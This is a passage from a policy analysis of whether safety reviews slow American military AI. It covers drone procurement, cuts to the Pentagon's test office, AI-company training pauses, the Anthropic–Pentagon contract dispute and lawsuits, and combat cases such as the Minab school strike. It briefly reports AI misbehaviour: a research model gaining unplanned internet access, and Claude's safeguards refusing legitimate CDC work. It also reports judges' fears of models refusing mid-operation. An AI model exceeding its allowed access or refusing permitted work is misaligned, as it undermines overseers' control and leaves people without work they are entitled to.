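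The published explanations are mainly about purchasing. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House committee in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could meet such a timetable only in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budget rules. Some companies that hoped to take part called the Pentagon's approach disorganised and confusing. The funding was split among a request to move $300 million from other uses, $200 million from Congress for 2024 and a request for $500 million for 2025. The Congressional Research Service also asked whether the drones could fly far enough for a war in the Pacific or cope with the weather there. These were mostly warnings about possible problems, and nobody has published an account of the problems that occurred.

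Senior review is not among these explanations. The research service mentions Directive 3000.09 only to ask whether Replicator would comply with it. According to DefenseScoop, Hicks said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, so some of them may not have needed the review. The Pentagon's inspector general investigated whether the chosen drones met the needs of American forces in the Pacific. Its report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), is classified, and no redacted version exists.

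The second phase of Replicator, which buys defences against small drones, was also slow. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced it in September 2024, and the Pentagon announced the first purchase more than fifteen months later, in January 2026. During that time, Hegseth transferred the work to a new task force. Senior review is unlikely to explain this delay either.

Replicator therefore supports the complaint that the Pentagon buys drones too slowly, but it offers little evidence that safety rules are to blame. According to WTMA, its defenders say it has at least forced the Pentagon to change how it buys weapons. If they are right, later programmes could be faster without any change in testing.

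### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work that got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly, and the Pentagon estimated that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

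Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. It checks the services' operational tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress, but it cannot cancel a programme. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding, at the risk of losing an independent check (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

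GAO audited the result a year later and reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month and recovered to 45 by January 2026. The group that covers land warfare, which would presumably oversee an Army drone swarm, had 5 of its original 19 positions. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, partly because of the staff cuts.

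GAO found that the smaller staff could oversee less, which makes it more likely that troops receive weapons with shortcomings nobody has documented. The cuts also caused a delay, because the office's staff lost access to test data for about two months when Hegseth ended its contractor support. Where the law still requires operational tests before full production, a shortage of people to assess them could delay programmes.

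Members of both armed services committees objected in an August letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cuts. They asked who had calculated the $300 million and how, and complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more money than the cuts save. That is plausible, but it is a forecast, as the Pentagon's estimate is, and the article gives no figure.

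Senator Gallego warned in his June letter about Directive 3000.09 that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians, so that the host country closes its bases or airspace to American forces. If that happened, skipping a few months of tests could lose the United States far more time than it saved.

The administration nevertheless asked Congress to cut the office's budget by a further two-thirds for fiscal 2027. The previous year's defense act had already required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The Senate committee's June draft would also expand the office's duties to include ensuring that autonomous weapons perform as expected against an adaptive enemy, according to the Arms Control Association.

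The cuts could provide some of the missing evidence about how much safety measures slow weapons programmes. Researchers could compare the programmes that left the oversight list in 2025 with those that stayed on it, to see whether the first group began to meet its deadlines more often and whether its weapons failed more often. They would have to exclude programmes that left because they had ended, and allow for the possibility that officials kept the riskiest ones on the list. GAO's latest finding that milestones were postponed can't settle the question, because the cuts are recent and major weapons take many years to develop.

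The Pentagon could make a second comparison among fast-track programmes, which use the "middle tier of acquisition" procedure to reach the field quickly. In February 2026 the test office oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts, according to the U.S. Senate letter. The office's staff worry that the services choose this route to avoid operational tests. If they do, many of the fastest programmes already operate with little independent testing, and the Pentagon could measure how much time they gain from it.

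### Pauses at AI companies

Frontier AI companies have begun to publish how long they delay their own work for safety. These delays are voluntary and concern civilian research, but they affect the military because the Pentagon buys the resulting models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

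Delaying one training run by six weeks can set a company's research back by less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's decision to delay a run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so the delayed run can start with better methods. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not from observation, and the true figure could be several times larger.

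The table compares these periods with the rough range of three to nine months for the American lead over China in frontier models.

| Delay | Length | Share of a nine-month lead | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days | 4% | 12% |
| Anthropic's delay, by the calendar | at least 42 days | at least 15% | at least 46% |
| Anthropic's delay, as the AI Futures Project estimates its effect | 2–3 days | about 1% | 2–3% |

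The length of these delays probably overstates the loss to the United States, because when one company stops, its American competitors can continue. A government order that stopped all of them would slow the country more. Repeated pauses would also add up, and if AI research keeps accelerating, a six-week pause in 2027 could mean more lost progress than a six-week pause in 2026.

Anthropic's delay could even protect the American lead, because it is partly meant to improve security. Suppose stealing a new model would let China close a nine-month gap. On the calendar figure, the extra security makes up for a six-week delay if it lowers the chance of such a theft by about 15 percentage points. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, a reduction of one percentage point is enough.

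## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a case study

Anthropic chose to delay its own training run in November 2026. Earlier that year, it had refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its models, and the Pentagon responded by trying to exclude the company from all defence work. The lawsuits that followed made emails, contract terms and an internal risk memo public, leaving a more detailed record than most restrictions on military AI have left.

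### Two limits in the contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the evidence is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the order, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and then, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

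The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than the public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed staff to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. The public version of Claude has software that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score, and Anthropic can see neither that score nor what Pentagon staff type into the model. The undisputed evidence in court was that the limits were purely contractual, although Fortune (2026) reported that safeguards built into Claude also enforced them. If an officer had connected Claude to a fully autonomous weapon, Anthropic could not have prevented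 it and might never have found out.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon wanted to replace all the usage restrictions with a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary who also runs the Barrier Removal Board, from December to early March. While they were negotiating, Hegseth's January memo made "any lawful use" the department-wide standard.

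Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the government to use and essential to it.

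Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use, according to Fortune (2026). At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

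Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the elected president and Congress should decide how the military uses AI, rather than Anthropic's unelected managers. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

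This argument holds even if Anthropic's limits are wise. A company that can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid strikes on a country where it has customers. A military that buys from five vendors could also end up with five sets of rules, and a commander would have to know which model each system used. The Pentagon also said that existing laws and military policies covered Anthropic's concerns.

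Officials also feared that a vendor could refuse a use that troops needed in combat. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that accepting "all lawful purposes" would prevent Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Michael later told the court that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. If his account is right, the company's proposal had a serious defect, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

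Missile defence and drone swarms are this side's best examples. A ban on autonomy would make both useless, because a crew may have only seconds to react to a salvo of missiles and the hypothetical swarm has to work without radio links.

It is less clear that Anthropic's limit would have done so. Shooting down a missile usually kills nobody, so it may not count as "lethal autonomous warfare". The Phalanx gun also does it without a language model. The swarm is a harder case for Anthropic because the drones hunt launchers that have crews. But the drones would probably not need a frontier model to recognize launchers, and the Army could buy simpler software from another company.

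### Anthropic's case

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He supported using AI to defeat autocratic adversaries and pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. The company also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch vendors if the Pentagon could not accept the two limits.

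Anthropic defended its limit on weapons mainly by arguing that frontier models are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", where a mistake could kill people. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how the company's models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

Anthropic's objection to mass domestic surveillance was partly about law. Agencies can already lawfully collect many separate facts about a person, and AI could combine them for millions of people at once. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for this, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would offer little protection. DW reported that he also called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values".

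Companies usually exaggerate what their products can do. Anthropic told the Pentagon, a large customer, that its product was not reliable enough for a job, and risked losing the contract, which makes the claim more credible. But Anthropic also markets itself as cautious, and a public refusal may win it customers elsewhere.

Claude's error rate at selecting targets would settle the question, but neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published one, and the court's 59-page ruling doesn't include one from either side. If Claude would choose targets as well as a trained operator, keeping it out of autonomous weapons deprives the armed forces of a useful capability wherever an enemy can jam their radios, but they lose nothing if it would often choose wrongly.

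The Pentagon could measure this, because it evaluates models with prompts that imitate real tasks. The two sides could also have agreed to lift the limit on weapons once a model passed a set of tests, because Amodei based his objection on what today's technology can safely do. Tests could not settle the dispute over surveillance in the same way, because a more capable model would make mass surveillance more effective, which is what Anthropic feared.

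### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation under section 3252, a 2010 provision on military purchasing, and to Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the designation under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

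Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing them in public. She stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another AI vendor.

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. In a memo of 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Anthropic responded with uncontested evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers then said real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and argued instead that the company might deliver a secretly altered new version. Lin replied that many other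 software vendors could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

In April, however, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the Pentagon during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June.

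On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered it reasonable to designate Anthropic after the company refused to allow the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

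Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot switch Claude off does not fully answer Katsas, because a model trained to refuse certain requests could stop halfway through a task without anyone at the company doing anything. Testing is the obvious way to discover such refusals before a battle.

At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The same concern applies to any replacement, since the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in September, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

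The rulings left the government's four measures in this position:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Lin struck it down |
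| Designation under section 4713 | The appeals court upheld it |

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

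Until the full court acts, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of the purchases that section 4713 covers. Neither court had to decide whether the two limits made military sense.

### Did the limits block an operation?

There is no public evidence that either limit ever stopped a military operation. American forces used Claude in their campaign against Iran during the dispute. The Pentagon had every reason to tell Lin about any blocked operation it knew of, but it cited only two incidents.

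One of them involved a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some of its staff's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's safeguards can obstruct legitimate work. But those safeguards were separate from the two limits in the Pentagon's contract, and the Pentagon was using a different version of the model.

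In the other incident, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Michael did not say that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. If he was right, the limits ruled out two things the Pentagon did not plan to do, so they hardly constrained it at the time. But his statement about weapons is hard to reconcile with the American military's long-standing interest in autonomy. The Pentagon could also have changed its plans before the two-year agreement ended.

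Some effects of the limits would not appear in a court record. Planners who knew about the limits may never have proposed an operation that would have broken them, just as engineers may design a weapon to avoid senior review. The Pentagon may also have kept an example of such effects secret. But it filed its entire administrative record in Lin's case publicly, so if a classified example exists, the government chose to defend the designation without it.

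### What removing the vendor cost

The disruption from removing Anthropic is better documented than any disruption from its safety restrictions. Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post, and the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that contractors had seen contracts terminated, partnerships frozen and workflows "thrown into disarray". One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

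None of this measures how much time the military lost. The trade associations were supporting Anthropic in the case, and Lin's order of 26 March stopped much of the disruption after a month.

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In July the Air Force ordered its units to remove the products by that date, but it reversed course in August. The reversal might mean that units could not easily do without Claude, or only that the legal position had become uncertain.

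To replace a model, a unit needs a new licence, but it also has to rebuild the tools it connected to the old model and check the new one for different mistakes. If that took a full six months, the time lost would equal two-thirds of a nine-month American lead over China, or twice a three-month lead. The loss would be smaller where staff could keep using Claude during the change. Switching to a model from a company without a security clearance could take much longer, since Anthropic's own clearance took 18 months.

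The government was also reluctant to give up Anthropic's newest model. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around that time. The NSA kept using it while the Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

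Lin thought this collaboration was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that when Mythos finds a software flaw, engineers can check it before acting, whereas a commander in battle may have no time to check advice. That would be a sensible reason to use Anthropic's models for some tasks and not others, but Hegseth did not distinguish between tasks in his announcement.

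Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other military clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made the estimate for a lawsuit and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons both to be careful with the figure and to make the harm look large. The government pointed out that the company had kept growing between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her order was protecting the company by then.

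Supporters of the speed argument could say that Anthropic caused all this disruption by refusing standard terms, and supporters of restrictions could answer that the Pentagon caused it by demanding new terms from a vendor whose work it had praised for two years. The Pentagon could have limited the disruption by stopping its purchases of Claude and accepting Amodei's help with switching to a replacement. Most of the extra disruption came from its decision to punish Anthropic as well as replace it.

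### The terms other companies accepted

Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI agreed to the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He was describing a competitor that had just won business from his company, so his opinion is weak evidence. If the layer is software that can block requests, it could be stronger than Anthropic's limits, which were only written terms. It could also make a model stop unexpectedly during an operation, which is the failure that worried Katsas.

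Many people at the other companies sympathized with Anthropic. Fortune reported that more than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on the military use of their company's models. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. If that was true, one company's refusal could not delay the military for long, which weakens the claim that Anthropic's limits endangered the American advantage. It would also mean that the limits could not prevent much, because the Pentagon could use a competitor's model to build the same autonomous weapon without Claude. Such limits would have a large effect, good or bad, only if every leading company insisted on them.

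### What one case can show

The dispute is weak evidence for either side's general claim. It involved one company, and the military facts that matter most may be classified. Both parties also had a lot to gain from having their version of events believed. Anthropic was defending its reputation and revenue, while the Pentagon was bargaining with other AI companies that would notice how it treated Anthropic. Michael negotiated the contract and also wrote the risk assessment, a task that the Pentagon's rules assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

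The case is still evidence against particular claims. The Pentagon's original warning that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle did not hold up in court. The Pentagon also gave Anthropic a high-level clearance and a large contract while both limits were in force, which contradicts any suggestion that a vendor that sets limits can't be useful to the military.

The dispute also gives little support to the norm-setting argument. Some of Anthropic's competitors accepted the terms it had refused, and the court record contains no evidence that China noticed the limits or copied them. A supporter of the argument could reply that a private company's terms are not a fair test, because the argument is about limits that a state adopts.

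### Contracts as a way of setting limits

The case shows how weak contractual limits can be. The customer can break a limit that the vendor has no way to monitor. It can also replace the vendor and, under the September ruling, may declare the vendor a security risk for refusing. A company with fewer other customers than Anthropic would probably have given in by the deadline.

Anthropic's limits were also vague. "Lethal autonomous warfare" is not a term in Directive 3000.09. A commander should know before an attack whether the limit covered a warship's operator-supervised gun firing at a crewed aircraft, but two careful lawyers could disagree about that.

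The Pentagon also objects to a company's managers writing the limits at all, and better drafting would not remove that objection. Even people who like Anthropic's two limits have reason to worry about this arrangement, because the same managers could later drop the limits or add worse ones. NSPM-11's clause against vendors disabling military systems guards against one abuse of that power, but it does not specify which uses of AI should be off limits.

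Congress could pass a law on autonomous weapons, such as the rules in the Senate committee's June draft. The law would apply whichever company supplied the model, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing vendors. Elected officials would have written it, which is what Hegseth said he wanted.

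## How military AI and automated weapons have performed in use

If the speed argument is right, armed forces that field automated systems early should gain more than they lose through faults that longer testing would have caught. Combat and trials since 2003 provide some evidence on this, although the systems that failed were not always the least tested.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system whose software can classify a threat and fire with little help from its crew. During the invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, crews fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

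Patriot missiles also shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, one destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot (FlightGlobal, 2004). Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it.

Several things went wrong before the Tornado was shot down. The aircraft carried equipment that answers a coded radio signal to show that it is friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that British investigators suspected this equipment had lost power while appearing to the Tornado's crew to work normally. The Patriot's software misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and Patriot crews were allowed to defend themselves against such missiles. The battery was also working alone, without its usual communications equipment, so nobody elsewhere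 could easily correct the mistake. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures in "perceived self-defense".

The procedures were poorly suited to the Iraq war. The Defense Science Board explained that the Army had trained crews to trust largely automatic software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, they faced nine missiles among 41,000 allied flights, so even if errors were very rare, one was likely to result in hitting an allied aircraft.

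The Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, so nobody had rushed it into the field. Exercises had repeatedly shown that the identification equipment worked badly, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. More testing would have helped only if someone had acted on the results.

After the 2003 shootdowns, commanders barred Patriot crews from using the fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. That restriction added little risk in Iraq, where a missile arrived every few days. It could be very dangerous in a war over Taiwan, where dozens might arrive together and a crew could not approve each shot in time. The need for speed is therefore a stronger argument for automatic fire in missile defence against China than the Iraqi experience suggests. But pilots have to trust the batteries, and in 2003 some feared the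 Patriots more than Iraqi air defences.

### Faults that begin with the contract

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, traces such accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software. Most earlier research blamed either the complexity of the technology or the habits of the organisation using it. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that this research leaves out the years when contractors write the software and its future users have little say.

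One of Ding's examples is the USS John S. McCain, a destroyer that collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew were confused about which stations controlled the steering and the engines, partly because the touchscreen system was hard to understand. A sailor who tried the system during its design could have pointed this out.

Ding's explanation partly supports both sides of the American debate. It gives the Pentagon a reason to release early versions to the troops and improve them quickly, as Hegseth's "pace-setting projects" are supposed to do. It is also a reason to give those troops time to find faults and to make the contractor fix them, which takes longer than a demonstration. The Pentagon might get safer software sooner if it spent less time on contracting and more on user trials.

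### Maven in the war against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, to plan its part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Before Maven, staff gathered information from separate systems. Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

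Maven puts the data on a single map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in drone and satellite images, and a person checks the labels. The system then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike a target by distance, fuel and time. A user can order the strike from the same screen, and the system helps assess the damage afterwards.

Accounts of Claude's role in targeting differ. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites Washington Post sources who said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. A source told CBS News that it mainly sifts and summarises intelligence reports. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes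 Claude as an add-on, because Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than language models. These accounts may all be partly true, since a model that only summarises reports can still influence which sites an officer looks at first.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people made every final decision to shoot (DefenseScoop). Other claims about the gain are more specific but use different baselines. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) measures it against the opening of the 2003 Iraq war, while CSIS measures it against what was possible before Maven.

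| Claimed gain | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many targets in the first 24 hours | What was possible before Maven | CSIS |
| More than double the tempo | The opening of the 2003 Iraq war | Kane and Chaudhry |
| About 20 staff matching more than 2,000 | A targeting cell from the 2003 war | An assessment of exercises in 2023–2024, quoted by CSIS |
| Targeting five times faster with language models | Maven's earlier gains from image recognition | An anonymous official, quoted by CSIS |

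American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that number also depended on how many aircraft and missiles they had and how weak Iran's defences were. The pace soon fell. Central Command claimed more than 5,000 targets in ten days, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days, in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. These figures average about 500 targets a day over the first ten days and about 285 a day over the last four weeks. The software had not become slower, so something else, such as a shortage of weapons or worthwhile targets, probably limited the campaign by then.

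The exercise result is more persuasive, because it compares the staff needed for similar work. Even if the work really took four times as many people as claimed, a command could do with 80 people what used to take 2,000. All American combatant commands now use Maven, and it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

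This is good evidence that AI can help an army fight faster, but weaker evidence for fielding AI with less testing. The Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017 and had already put it through years of exercises when the war began.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

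The main error was made years before the war. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards but was walled off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the military's official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late.

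People then missed or skipped several chances to catch the mistake:

- Senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources told CNN that they did so for "expediency" (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).
- An optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence exists, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.
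- Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, Air Force Times reported, citing Politico.

Early accounts mostly cleared the software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people and outdated information, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. But in September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry had listed overreliance on AI among the preventable failures, according to Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The site was among the targets Maven had recommended for attack. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, according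 to a Chinese report on the inquiry, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

The Minab strike could have happened without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because target databases still listed the embassy at its old address. AI probably contributed to the Minab strike because it helped staff produce targets faster than they could check them, and because some staff trusted it to do checks that it was not doing.

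Directive 3000.09 would not have prevented this, because Maven is not a weapon and the missiles flew where their crews had aimed them. A rule requiring someone to compare each site with recent satellite pictures might have prevented it. If each comparison took two hours, a hundred analysts could check 1,000 sites in two and a half working days. The United States chose when to start the war, so it could have done this beforehand. The rule would be much harder to follow if an enemy attacked first, or if the targets were mobile launchers that moved every hour.

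Better software might also have helped. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, the failure was preventable because targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt another check. By November, Palantir was stressing civilian protection in its marketing (TIME, *Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026).

There is no public sign that the strike slowed the American campaign, and the United States probably kept its military advantage over Iran despite a terrible mistake. Supporters of the speed argument could point to this. A similar mistake in a crisis with China could matter far more, since it might kill Chinese civilians before either government had decided to fight.

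### Ukraine's AI-guided drones

Ukraine's war with Russia offers the best evidence for fielding AI quickly. Most small attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam those links. With AI guidance, the pilot finds and locks onto a target, and a cheap computer on the drone then follows the image for the last few hundred metres, so jamming the link during that stretch no longer protects the target.

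In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. By her account, operators now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Even if the guidance computer doubled the price of a drone, the cost of destroying a target would fall by at least half.

Bondar's figures come from the experience of Ukrainian developers and soldiers, not a controlled trial. Pilots may also save the better drones for easier targets. But the improvement is so large that it would probably still be substantial even if the figures were a good deal exaggerated. Few of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had this guidance, so it cannot explain much of the country's success with drones up to then. Ukraine and Russia also avoid jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable.

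Software that finds its own targets has done less well. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. His company and the other Ukrainian drone makers that spoke to Military Times leave the decision to strike to a person, partly to protect civilians.

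This division matters for American policy, because Ukraine's clearest success is with semi-autonomous drones, which the Pentagon could field without senior review.

American versions would still have to pass tests, and Ukraine can test its drones in combat, which the United States cannot do in peacetime. Ukrainian soldiers try a new version against real jamming and tell the maker what failed, often within days. If a drone misses, the army loses a cheap aircraft. The Pentagon can copy the quick updates, but it needs test ranges to replace the battlefield. American products have suffered from the lack of battlefield testing. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian forces had stopped using the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril, after it crashed and missed its targets.

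### Failures in American trials

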